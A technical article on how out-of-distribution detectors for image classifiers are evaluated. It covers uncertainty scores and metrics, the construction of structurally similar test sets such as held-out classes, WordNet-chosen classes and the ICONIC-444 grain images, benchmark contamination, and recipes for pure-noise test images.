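# Evaluating out-of-distribution detection with structurally similar and pure-noise test inputs

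## The three classes of test input and what each is meant to test

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different source than the model's training data. A detector gives every input an uncertainty score, and the surrounding system can discard high-scoring inputs or send them to a person. Researchers test a detector by running it on inputs whose origin they know. Many benchmarks combine examples held back from the training data, inputs that resemble those examples but belong to another class, and random noise.

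A classifier needs a detector because it must pick one of its known classes for any input at all. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, photographed 444 classes of small objects with an industrial sorting machine, in which items slide down a chute and fall past a camera against a blue background. One of their tasks uses about 83,000 of these images to train a neural network on 12 varieties of wheat. For each image $x$ the network computes 12 numbers $f_1(x), \dots, f_{12}(x)$, called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

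$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The classifier's probabilities always add up to one, and it has no "not wheat" class. It therefore labels both a grain of rye and an image of random pixels as some variety of wheat.

In such cases, the probabilities often do not spread out evenly over the 12 varieties, because exponentials grow fast and turn a modest lead in one logit into a large lead in probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed Gaussian noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the network assigned the noise to a digit with an average probability of 91%. Training does not discourage this, since it only requires a classifier to separate the known classes from each other. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*,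 give the example of a cat-dog classifier shown an airplane. If the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier may label it confidently, although an airplane looks like neither.

### In-distribution, out-of-distribution and kinds of shift

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that supplied the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used set of benchmarks, defines a distribution as OOD if some region holds nearly all of its probability and practically none of the training distribution's. Pictures of cars are OOD for a data set of labelled animals, because a car picture with its label has no probability under the training distribution.

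Inputs can differ from the training data in two ways. Semantic shift introduces a new class, such as rye falling past the wheat camera. Covariate shift changes the appearance of a known class, as when dust on the lens blurs a wheat kernel. Most OOD benchmarks test only whether a detector catches semantic shift. Zhang and colleagues count a blurred dog as in-distribution because "dog" is still the correct label. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) disagree about medical images in *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical benchmarks. Hospitals often have too little data to train a model that copes with a different scanner, so a warning that the images have changed may be more useful than an attempt to classify them. Pure noise doesn't fit either description well. It has no correct label, so benchmarks group it with the unseen classes.

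### Three tests for a wheat classifier

The held-out test set for the wheat task contains about 23,700 images of the same 12 varieties, which a detector should accept. When it rejects one, the machine throws away good grain, and Krumpl and colleagues consider even a 5% loss unacceptable in most real applications.

Rye, barley and triticale make structurally similar OOD inputs. The camera, lighting and background are the same as for wheat, and much of the grain looks the same to a non-expert, so the detector has to rely on the grain itself. Other benchmarks get the same effect by holding out some classes of a single data set. If the detector accepts rye, it has missed an unknown that can appear on the conveyor, and the rye is classified as a wheat variety.

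Images of random pixels contain nothing to recognise. Krumpl and colleagues include noise and other synthetic images to probe weaknesses such as camera failures, data corruption and transmission errors. A detector that accepts noise would let a machine with a failed sensor keep reporting wheat varieties. Accepting noise also makes the detector's other results less reliable, because a low score then no longer implies that the image contained a wheat-like object, or any object.

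Success on one kind of input guarantees little about another. A detector that rejects everything is right about all the rye and noise images but wrong about all the wheat. One that reacts only to gross changes in pixel statistics may reject every noise image yet accept all the rye. Benchmark designers usually expect ID inputs to score lowest, similar inputs higher and noise highest, but that order needs its own justification.

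### From scores to error rates

A system rejects an input $x$ if its score $u(x)$ is at or above a threshold $\lambda$. Engineers can set the threshold from ID data alone by choosing the value that accepts a fixed share of ID inputs. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, is the share of OOD inputs the system accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. At that setting, it rejects about 1,185 good kernels in the wheat test set. Krumpl and colleagues therefore argue for reporting FPR99 as well. Accepting 99% of ID inputs reduces the number of rejected good kernels to about 237 but lets more foreign material through. FPR99 requires a large test set because, with 1,000 ID images, the threshold would depend on the ten most uncertain ones.

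AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures detection without requiring a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ID input. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. A test with rye and noise yields a separate AUROC for each, and averaging the two can hide a failure on either.

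### Four scores

Papers disagree about the sign of the score. Zhang and colleagues let high values mean OOD, while many of the original methods let high values mean ID. With high always meaning uncertain, the oldest of the common scores is the maximum softmax probability, subtracted from one:

$$u_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$$

It is high when the network gives no class a large probability. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, however, so adding 10 to every logit changes nothing. The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps that lost information about overall size. In its simplest form it is

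$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

and it is high when all the logits are small. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One of its own test images and a photograph of a house number received maximum softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, practically a tie, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. That is a single hand-picked pair, useful for seeing the mechanism and no measure of how often it helps.

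Both of these detectors are logit-based: they use only the classifier's class outputs. A feature-based detector looks at the network's internal representation $\phi(x)$ instead, usually the layer just before the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean $\mu_c$ of the training features for each class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

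$$u_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

It measures how far the input lies from every known class, giving more weight to differences in directions where the training features vary little. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) show in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* that the distance separates ID from OOD images very differently at shallow and deep layers.

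The last of the four scores relies on a distinction between two sources of uncertainty. Suppose two wheat varieties produce some kernels that look identical. The network will be uncertain which variety such a kernel belongs to, and more training images will not help. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the outcome. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has had no chance to learn, and more data can reduce it. *Bayesian Topological Convolutional Neural Nets* (2025) notes that this distinction assumes a fixed precision of measurement. A sharper camera might reveal differences between the kernels.

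A single softmax output mixes the two. Li and colleagues make this a central objection to logit-based detectors, which measure doubt about which known class is right, whereas the question is whether any of them is. An ensemble offers a way to separate the sources. Researchers train $M$ networks on the same task, or run one network $M$ times while randomly switching off some of its units, and compare the predictions $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$. With $H$ for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and $\bar{p}$ for the average prediction, the mutual information is

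$$u_{\text{MI}}(x) = H[\bar{p}(x)] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p^{(m)}(x)]$$

The score is high when the networks make confident predictions that differ. Suppose there are two networks and two varieties, A and B. If one network puts all its probability on A and the other puts all of it on B, the average is an even split with entropy $\log 2$, each single prediction has entropy zero, and the score is $\log 2$. If both networks give A and B equal probability, the average has the same entropy but so does each prediction, and the score is zero. An ambiguous wheat kernel should produce the even split in every network, and an unfamiliar grain should produce disagreement. The second expectation needs to be tested, since networks trained on the same images can also agree on the same wrong answer. The two-term decomposition is standard, although *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in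 Machine Learning* (2022) questions whether entropy and mutual information are the right measures.

### How noise entered the tests

Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Earlier work on anomalies had often used low-quality or proprietary data, so Hendrycks and Gimpel took existing public data sets and treated them as OOD for one another. They also used synthetic noise as test input alongside these realistic images. Their detector was the maximum softmax probability.

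Even then, noise was sometimes harder to detect than structurally similar inputs. For the digit classifier, the AUROC on handwritten characters from other alphabets was 0.96, between uniform noise at 0.99 and Gaussian noise at 0.90, although the characters look far more like digits than either kind of noise does. Printed letters were harder to detect than all three, at 0.85. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, Gaussian noise was slightly harder to detect than photographs of scenes, at 0.88 compared with 0.91.

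*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) used the same mixture to test ODIN, an improvement on the softmax baseline. ODIN divides the logits by a large constant before the softmax and shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. This shift tends to affect ID images more than OOD images. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the realistic OOD images came from TinyImageNet (objects), LSUN and iSUN (both scenes). The tests also included 10,000 Gaussian and 10,000 uniform noise images.

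Their baseline results show that AUROC and FPR95 can disagree about which inputs are easier to detect. On a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-100, the softmax score reached an AUROC of 0.843 on Gaussian noise and only 0.722 on shrunken TinyImageNet photographs, which suggests that noise was easier to detect. Yet the FPR95 was 99.2% on the noise and 79.2% on the photographs, so a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images also accepted almost every noise image. Both results are possible if the noise images all receive nearly the same score. If that score were below 84% of the ID scores and above the other 16%, the AUROC would be 0.84, but a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images would also accept all of the noise.

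ODIN cut the FPR95 on the Gaussian noise to 1.0%, compared with 55.9% on the TinyImageNet photographs. However, Liang and colleagues had tuned ODIN for each OOD set using 1,000 images from that set, so the detector tested on Gaussian noise had also been tuned on it. They report that the choice of tuning images seemed to matter little. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless require tuning images whose classes do not occur in the OOD test set, to avoid overoptimistic results.

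### "Near", "far" and noise

Much of the literature sorts OOD inputs into "near" and "far", and structurally similar inputs usually count as near, but the terms have no fixed meaning. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) describes near inputs as similar to the training data in both labels and style, and adds an "adjacent" category for inputs that overlap even more, such as the same face with a different expression. Gutbrod and colleagues expect a network trained on brain MRI scans to fail on CT scans, so they call the CT scans near-OOD even though the patients and diagnoses are the same. In the ICONIC-444 wheat task, every other food counts as near, so pasta is in the same group as rye grains.

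Zhang and colleagues use two rules in one benchmark suite. For CIFAR, they group data sets by content. For ImageNet, whose 1,000 varied classes make similarity hard to judge, they label data sets near-OOD if existing detectors find them difficult. Near-OOD inputs are therefore harder to detect on ImageNet partly because of how they were chosen. The ImageNet rule also makes iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) and OpenImage-O far-OOD, while Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, list both as near-OOD for the same ImageNet classifier. A detector's near-OOD result can therefore change with the grouping used, even if the detector and the images stay the same.

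*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), a learning theory paper, uses "far" differently. It calls distributions far when their supports, the sets of inputs they can produce, are more than a fixed distance apart. Uniform noise doesn't meet this condition. It can in principle produce any image, including a photograph of wheat, so its support contains the training data. But the chance of drawing such an image is negligible, and noise is still clearly OOD by the probability-based definition of Zhang and colleagues.

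People also use "far" for many inputs other than noise. For the wheat classifier, ICONIC-444 has separate groups for non-food objects such as glass and stones ("far"), photographs from four public data sets ("extreme") and 25 types of generated image ("synthetic"). Several of the generated types are random noise. Others are plain black, a single colour or regular stripes, and one is a wheat photograph with its colour channels shuffled. The shuffled photographs lie closer to real wheat in the network's feature space than most synthetic images do, so an average over the whole synthetic group cannot replace a separate result on noise.

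## Building the structurally similar test set

Rye makes a good test for a wheat classifier because it differs from wheat in class but in little else. If the rye photographs were also darker, a detector could reject all of them by reacting to brightness, so a perfect result would not be evidence that it recognises unfamiliar grain. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, found that newer detectors react more strongly to changes in appearance than to new classes. When they zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier gave the same answer, but two detectors ranked the picture as considerably more unusual.

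Researchers mainly build structurally similar test sets by holding out classes, choosing new classes by meaning, grading classes by difficulty, or generating images.

### Holding out classes

The simplest method needs only one labelled data set. Researchers remove some classes, train a classifier on the rest, and use the removed classes as OOD inputs. The camera, file format and collection procedure stay the same while the class varies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) builds its near-OOD sets this way. When the data has only two classes, "healthy" and "pathological", the model trains on one and the other appears only in the test set. This resembles the clinical problem of a disease missing from the training data.

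The drawback is that every split requires training a new model. Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) point out in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the method therefore cannot test an existing classifier as it stands.

The OOD class also has to be removed completely, from both the classifier's training data and the data used to fit the detector. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test on scanned documents in which memos were the OOD class and a distance-based detector reached an AUROC of only 0.326, far below chance. The classifier had trained on memos and the detector had been fitted partly on them, so the detector correctly scored them as in-distribution. After the classifier was retrained without memos, the same detector reached 0.911.

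A quick check can catch this mistake. A simple classifier that uses the labels can easily separate a leaked class from the others, but detectors without labels do badly on it. Balachandran therefore flags a split if the classifier is nearly perfect and no detector reaches 0.65. The check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. Across 24 standard benchmark pairs, it flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which is hard but not leaked, so the risk seems to lie in home-made splits.

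Even a clean split can give a misleading result if only one class is held out. *Testing the Test* (2026) shows that when the held-out class overlaps the remaining ones in the network's feature space, many of its members get low uncertainty scores, and for some choices of class the ranking can reverse. In the corrected document test, AUROC ranged from 0.818 for scientific papers to 0.911 for memos. Repeating the test with several held-out classes and reporting each result shows how much the result depends on the class chosen.

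### Choosing classes by meaning

To test an existing classifier without changing its training data, researchers take new classes from elsewhere. For ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class dataset, the usual source is ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which its classes came. Both take their labels from WordNet, a database that links each concept to broader and narrower ones. The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) uses distances in WordNet to select 1,000 "hard" classes close to the known ones and 1,000 "easy" classes further away. The distance in meaning varies between these two sets while the collection procedure stays roughly the same.

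The method needs a rule for deciding when a class is too close to the training classes to count as unknown. Recalcati and colleagues trained a classifier on scene images from Places365 and used ImageNet's object images as OOD inputs. Labeling a photograph of a bed "bedroom" is hardly an error, so they averaged three WordNet similarity measures and counted ImageNet classes above a threshold as in-distribution. Three thresholds reclassified 56, 90 and 140 of the 1,000 classes, and the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability was 0.640, 0.634 and 0.623, respectively. When they instead graded classes by hand, from 0 (same label as a known scene) to 3 (unrelated), and added images from another scene collection, one version of the test set gave 0.696. They suspect that some of the manual labels happen to agree with the network's mistakes. With photographs of house numbers as the OOD set, the same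 detector reached 0.948.

WordNet distance is also a poor guide to what photographs show. Yang and colleagues give the example of "aqualung" and "scuba diver", which are far apart in WordNet even though nearly every picture of either shows a diver wearing an aqualung. Violins and violas are close in meaning and almost impossible to tell apart unless they lie side by side. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, although WordNet does not list cattle under it.

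Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-21K by first removing every known class along with its broader and narrower terms. They also removed everything under "organism", because WordNet mixes biological and everyday categories there. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can distinguish from the known ones, and another six hours removing mislabelled images. The final set has 31,807 images in 637 classes. Its images come from almost the same source as those of the known classes, but it doesn't test how a detector handles unfamiliar animals or plants.

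Another difficulty is that nobody knows how broad a classifier's learned classes are. A network trained to separate dogs from vehicles may in effect separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is arguably a known animal with an unusual appearance.

Some researchers measure visual distance instead. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) computes four distances between data sets in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and clusters the sets into near, middle and far. Three versions of CLIP ordered the sets similarly on three of the distances, with rank correlations of at least 0.83. The fourth, which compares images with the names of the known classes, was unstable. This method removes the manual judgement, but makes the groups depend on CLIP's features.

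### Grading classes by difficulty

In *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) build a separate test for each combination of classifier and score, instead of using one fixed set of hard classes. All the tests draw from the same pool of ImageNet-21K classes.

For each unknown class $c$, they draw 200 images and set 50 aside for the final test. The other 150, the set $E_c$, measure how difficult the class is. With an uncertainty score between 0 and 1, such as $u_{\text{MSP}}$, the severity of the class is the model's average confidence on those images:

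$$s(c) = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{x \in E_c} \bigl(1 - u(x)\bigr)$$

A high value means the model tends to mistake the class for a known one. Galil and colleagues sort all the classes by severity and slide a window of 1,000 classes, the same as the number of known classes, along the list. They take eleven positions of the window, from easiest to hardest in steps of ten percentiles, as severity levels 0 to 10. They then test the model on the 50 reserved images per class. If the same images were used for both scoring and testing, a class could count as hard because a few of its images happened to be hard, and those images would then lower the test result.

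The pool and the percentile are the same for every model, but the classes at each level vary. Level 5 always means median difficulty for the model under test. In a comparison of 525 ImageNet classifiers, most unknown classes appeared at every level for one model or another, so difficulty depends heavily on the model. Viceroy butterflies were one exception. Every classifier labelled more than half of them as monarchs, a known class that differs from the viceroy by one black line across the hindwing.

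Grading two models this way tests them on different classes, which makes their results harder to compare. Galil and colleagues offer an argument for comparing models at the hardest level. Suppose model A scores better on its own hardest classes than model B does on B's. B's hardest classes can be no harder for A than A's own, so A must also beat B on B's hardest classes. The argument assumes that the classes with the highest average confidence also produce the lowest AUROC. That is usually a fair approximation, but AUROC depends on the whole spread of scores, not only the average. A mirrored argument applies to the easiest level, but no comparable argument applies to the levels in between.

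### Generating similar images

The fourth method needs no second data set. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, generate images that look like the training data but belong to none of its classes. They use a generative adversarial network, in which a generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into images and a discriminator $D$ tries to tell these from real ones. The generator minimises

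$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log(1 - D(G(z)))\bigr] + \lambda_p\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[d(x, G(z))\bigr] - \lambda_s\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[u_{\text{MI}}(G(z))\bigr]$$

The first term rewards images that look real. The second uses a perceptual distance $d$, which compares the activations of a training image $x$ and the generated image in a pretrained network and matches human judgements of similarity fairly well. The third rewards disagreement within an ensemble of classifiers, measured by mutual information. The weights $\lambda_p$ and $\lambda_s$ balance the terms. Together, the terms keep low-level appearance close to the training data while moving the content away from the known classes.

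Mukhoti and colleagues then keep only images with moderate disagreement, between 0.2 and 0.6 for CIFAR-10. Images below that range resemble the known classes too closely, and images above it differ from them too much. By a standard measure of distance between image sets, the remaining images were much closer to CIFAR-10 than pictures of house numbers are, and slightly closer than CIFAR-100 is. They were also harder to detect than existing test sets. A large vision transformer reached an AUROC of 0.914 on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs chosen to be difficult, but only 0.847 on the generated images.

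Many of these images consist of patches of known objects in an odd arrangement. Mukhoti and colleagues consider this acceptable because models rank in broadly the same order on generated and real test sets. It is less clear whether the images fall outside every known class. They checked this with a second ensemble, which mostly failed to assign the intended class, but it could also fail on a badly drawn image of a known class, such as a dog. The test also favours detectors that use mutual information, because the filter has removed the images on which they would fail.

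Newer work replaces the adversarial network with a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in steps. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) starts from ID images, uses a multimodal language model, and adjusts the result with the energy score of an ordinary classifier. As a test set, such images would have a similar weakness, because one existing detector partly defines their difficulty.

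### Known objects in "unknown" images

A structurally similar test set is valid only if its images contain no known objects. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K and looked for objects from its 1,000 classes. They left unclear images out of the count.

| Test set | How its makers chose the images | Images showing a known object |
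|---|---|---|
| Places | Scene classes thought absent from ImageNet-1K | 59.5% |
| Species | Species thought absent from ImageNet-21K | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | Classes far away in WordNet | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | Classes close by in WordNet | 41.6% |
| C-OOD, from Galil and colleagues | ImageNet-21K, filtered by class | 38.2% |
| Textures | Patterns such as stripes | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | Images that fooled one classifier | 20.2% |
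| OpenImage-O | Images that human labellers judged OOD | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 selected plant species | 2.5% |

With 400 images, sampling error is at most about five percentage points either way, too little to change the overall result. Some of the contamination comes from overlapping labels, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. The rest is incidental, such as a zebra in the "striped" class of Textures or a plate next to a table knife. Checking labels cannot find these incidental cases. SSB-easy is more contaminated than SSB-hard, even though its classes are further in meaning from ImageNet's.

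Contaminating the test set with known classes penalises better models. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a flying fox, an unknown animal, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges, which are a known class, and the benchmark counted this as an error. ResNet-50, a weaker network, predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and the benchmark counted this as a successful detection.

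A detector that rejects every truly unknown image in SSB-hard and treats the contaminated ones like any other ID image would have an FPR95 of about 40%, because the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs would also accept 95% of the contaminated 41.6%. On Places, the same detector would have an AUROC of about 0.70. But *ClusterMine* (2025) reports AUROCs above 0.90 on Places for all six detectors it compares, so these detectors reject many images that contain known objects. The detector with the best result on Places had the worst on NINCOv2, a hand-picked set with almost no overlap.

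Contamination can also hide differences between detectors. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species, the false positive rate fell by 25.6% for the softmax score and by 33.2% for the Mahalanobis distance.

De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, found the same photograph in both Places and ImageNet. They also report that 93.7% to 99.3% of the images in the traditional far-OOD sets pass a similarity threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet. These figures show how much the sets overlap visually with ImageNet, but they don't measure how many images contain known objects.

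Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) by hand. They chose 64 candidate classes, more than half of them from the Species dataset, and checked each against WordNet definitions, biological taxonomy and Wikipedia. They interpreted the ImageNet labels broadly, so a Sumatran orangutan does not count as unknown, because one keyword for the ImageNet class is "orangutan", even though another names only the Bornean species. Northern elephant seals do count as unknown, because they are not sea lions and, unlike sea lions, have no visible ears.

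They then looked at every image, with a classifier's five best guesses on screen as a reminder of the 1,000 known classes. They deleted any image in which a known object was or might have been visible, even partly, and any in which the unknown object was missing, such as photographs of animal tracks. This left 5,879 images, about 92 per class. NINCO also comes with a separate set of simple synthetic images.

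Yang and colleagues object that NINCO's images come from several sources outside ImageNet, so a detector may react to the source instead of the class. ImageNet-OOD avoids that problem but leaves out living things. Contaminated sets also remain in use. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still pairs NINCO with SSB-hard as its near-OOD test, although about four in ten SSB-hard images show a known object. An average over the two sets mixes a clean result with a contaminated one.

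### ICONIC-444 as a controlled case

ICONIC-444, published in January 2026, avoids most of these problems because Krumpl and colleagues produced all the main images themselves. All 3.1 million come from one sorting machine, each showing a different object. The team recorded one class at a time and cleaned the machine after each run. The known classes for four tasks come from the 387 food classes, and the remaining foods count as near-OOD.

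| Task | Known classes | Training images | Near-OOD classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almond | 7 | 9,400 | 380 |
| Wheat | 12 | 83,200 | 375 |
| Kernels | 29 | 365,300 | 358 |
| Food-grade | 324 | 291,600 | 63 |

The wheat task, for example, has 11,800 wheat images for validation in addition to its training and test images. The near tier has 500 images from each of the other 375 food classes (187,500 in all), and the far tier has 500 from each of 51 non-food classes. Six more non-food classes provide 10,000 images for tuning, so researchers don't have to tune a detector on the classes used to test it. The extreme tier has 102,100 public photographs, and the synthetic tier has 500 generated images of each type.

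From the near tier to the far tier, the camera and background stay the same while the objects become less like wheat. But the lighting was set up for food, so glass may appear overexposed or full of reflections. In the extreme tier, the camera and background also change.

The near tier is also much broader than the rye test that motivated it. Suppose a detector accepted every image from ten varieties of rye, barley and triticale and rejected all other foods. Its false positive rate on the near tier would be only 10/375, or 2.7%, even though it fails completely on the cereals most likely to contaminate wheat. Anyone interested in those cereals needs to look at the results for each class.

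When each class is recorded in its own session, a network may learn to recognize the session instead of the object. Krumpl and colleagues tested for this on the almond task. A network trained on images with the objects painted over reached 18.8% accuracy on seven classes, which they regard as guessing. A network trained on the original images reached 95.6%, and 91.4% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain blue. The backgrounds therefore carry little information about the class. Painting over the objects cannot reveal a change in the light that falls on them, so they also compared the camera's view of a white target with saved reference images.

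Reviewers who had not helped with the recording or cleaning then looked at 63,936 images and found unexpected objects in 25, or 0.04%. This check cannot confirm the wheat varieties, because the team cannot tell them apart by eye and has to trust the suppliers' labels.

### Biased selection and earlier exposure

Even a clean test set can still be biased if researchers use one model to find hard examples. ImageNet-O contains images on which a ResNet-50 was highly confident. When Galil and colleagues ran 525 classifiers on the set, ResNet-50 came last. That result is little evidence about ResNet-50 in general, because the set was built from its mistakes and leaves out those that only other models make. Researchers can remove this bias by grading difficulty separately for each model or by choosing the images without any model.

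The second problem is that many ImageNet-1K classifiers are pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which is also the source of ImageNet-OOD, SSB and Galil and colleagues' pool. A model may therefore have already trained on the supposedly unknown classes, and perhaps on the same images. Krumpl and colleagues argue that this inflates detection results.

The evidence that pretraining on a class makes it easier to detect as out-of-distribution is mixed. Galil and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K improved detection of classes from ImageNet-21K, but the improvement could also come from better features in general. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested for the effect directly by comparing a model with and without such pretraining, and saw no special benefit for the NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K. Pretraining on a class also does not guarantee that a detector will flag it. A transformer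 trained to recognise the ImageNet-21K classes correctly labelled 92% of Galápagos fur seals as fur seals, but a detector built on a pretrained transformer for ImageNet-1K accepted 98% of them as known, often as sea lions.

The safest control is to train from scratch, as Krumpl and colleagues do for the two networks in their main comparison. They also test pretrained models. The industrial photographs of rye and glass are probably still new to those models, but the extreme tier includes pictures from ImageNet, which may not be.

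## Building the pure-noise test set

A few lines of code can generate any number of noise images, and nobody has to check them for known objects because none shows a class from the training data. But different ways of generating noise produce very different images, and preprocessing can change them further before they reach the detector.

### The recipes

A colour image stores three values for each pixel (red, green and blue), here on a scale from 0 to 1. In a uniform-noise image, each value is drawn independently, with all values on that scale equally likely, so a 32 by 32 image takes 3,072 draws. Neighbouring pixels are therefore unrelated, whereas in a photograph they usually have similar values.

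Gaussian noise draws each value from a bell curve, usually centred on 0.5. Some draws fall outside the valid range, and clipping moves them to the nearest end, 0 or 1. Liang and colleagues used a standard deviation of 1, which is large compared with the range. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the share of values that end up exactly at 0 or 1 is

$$P(x \le 0) + P(x \ge 1) = 2\,\Phi(-0.5) \approx 0.62$$

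About 31% of the values are 0, another 31% are 1, and 38% lie in between. The distribution has lost most of its bell shape, and the image looks more like random switching between 0 and 1.

Other researchers use the same name for much weaker noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues pick a standard deviation between 0.05 and 0.5 for each image. At 0.05, nearly all values lie between 0.35 and 0.65, which gives a dull grey grain. At 0.5, about 32% of values are clipped to 0 or 1. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the 0–255 scale of image files, with a mean of 128 and standard deviations of 32, 64 and 128. Clipping affects almost no values at 32, about 5% at 64 and about 32% at 128. A result on "Gaussian noise" is therefore hard to interpret unless the standard deviation is reported.

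Rademacher noise sets each colour channel of a pixel to 0 or 1 with equal probability, so every pixel is black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan or magenta.

A permuted image is a real photograph with its pixels shuffled, keeping each pixel's three colour values together. It has the same colours in the same amounts as the photograph, so a detector cannot recognise it from overall brightness or colour. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) made half of their noise images this way in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

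Hein and colleagues then smoothed both their permuted and uniform noise with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. This makes neighbouring pixels similar, as in a photograph, but also removes contrast. A filter with a standard deviation of $s$ pixels divides the standard deviation of independent noise by about $2s\sqrt{\pi}$. With $s = 10$, the smallest value that Bitterwolf and colleagues use for smoothed uniform noise, the noise's standard deviation falls from 0.289 to 0.008, or about two steps on the 0–255 scale. The image would be practically flat grey, so both groups stretch the smoothed values back to the full range. Bitterwolf and colleagues also have a version that stretches each colour channel separately and another that stays close to a randomly chosen colour.

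Each value in a Blobs image starts as 1 with a probability of 70% and as 0 otherwise. The image is then smoothed, and all values below 0.75 become 0. Depending on the filter, roughly 6% to 28% of the values in each channel remain above 0, and they form bright coloured patches on black.

| Recipe | Value range | Histogram | Spatial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Full | Flat | None |
| Clipped Gaussian | Full or narrower, depending on the standard deviation | Bell curve, with spikes at 0 and 1 if the spread is large | None |
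| Rademacher | Only 0 and 1 | Two equal spikes | None |
| Permuted pixels | Same as the source photograph | Same as the source photograph | None |
| Smoothed uniform noise | Full, after stretching | Roughly bell-shaped | Strong, over tens of pixels |
| Smoothed permuted pixels | Narrower than the source, unless stretched | Source's average colour, less spread | Over a few pixels |
| Blobs | 0, or 0.75 to 1 | Mostly 0 | Patches a few pixels wide |

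No noise recipe preserves every property of the in-distribution images, so comparing a detector's results across recipes can help show what it responds to. If it rejects uniform noise but accepts permuted pixels, it may have been reacting to the uniform noise's unusual histogram. If it rejects both but accepts smoothed noise, it may depend on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

### How averaging turns noise grey

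Uniform noise looks chaotic up close, but its average is very predictable. A single value has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.289$. The average of one colour channel over a 32 by 32 image still has a mean of 0.5, but its standard deviation is only

$$\frac{0.289}{\sqrt{32 \times 32}} \approx 0.009$$

About 95% of such images have a channel average between 0.48 and 0.52. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, the standard deviation of that average falls to 0.0013.

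Many image classifiers average their features over all positions before computing the logits, so uniform noise may produce averages close to those of a flat grey image. The similarity depends on the earlier layers. For example, a filter that responds to sharp contrast between neighbouring pixels will respond all over a noise image, and if the network sets negative responses to zero, the positive ones do not cancel in the average. Whether or not the averages resemble those of a grey image, they are nearly the same for different noise images from one recipe, so these images may receive nearly the same score. That would fit the CIFAR-100 result described earlier, in which noise had a fairly high AUROC although almost all of it passed the 95% threshold.

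### What happens before the network

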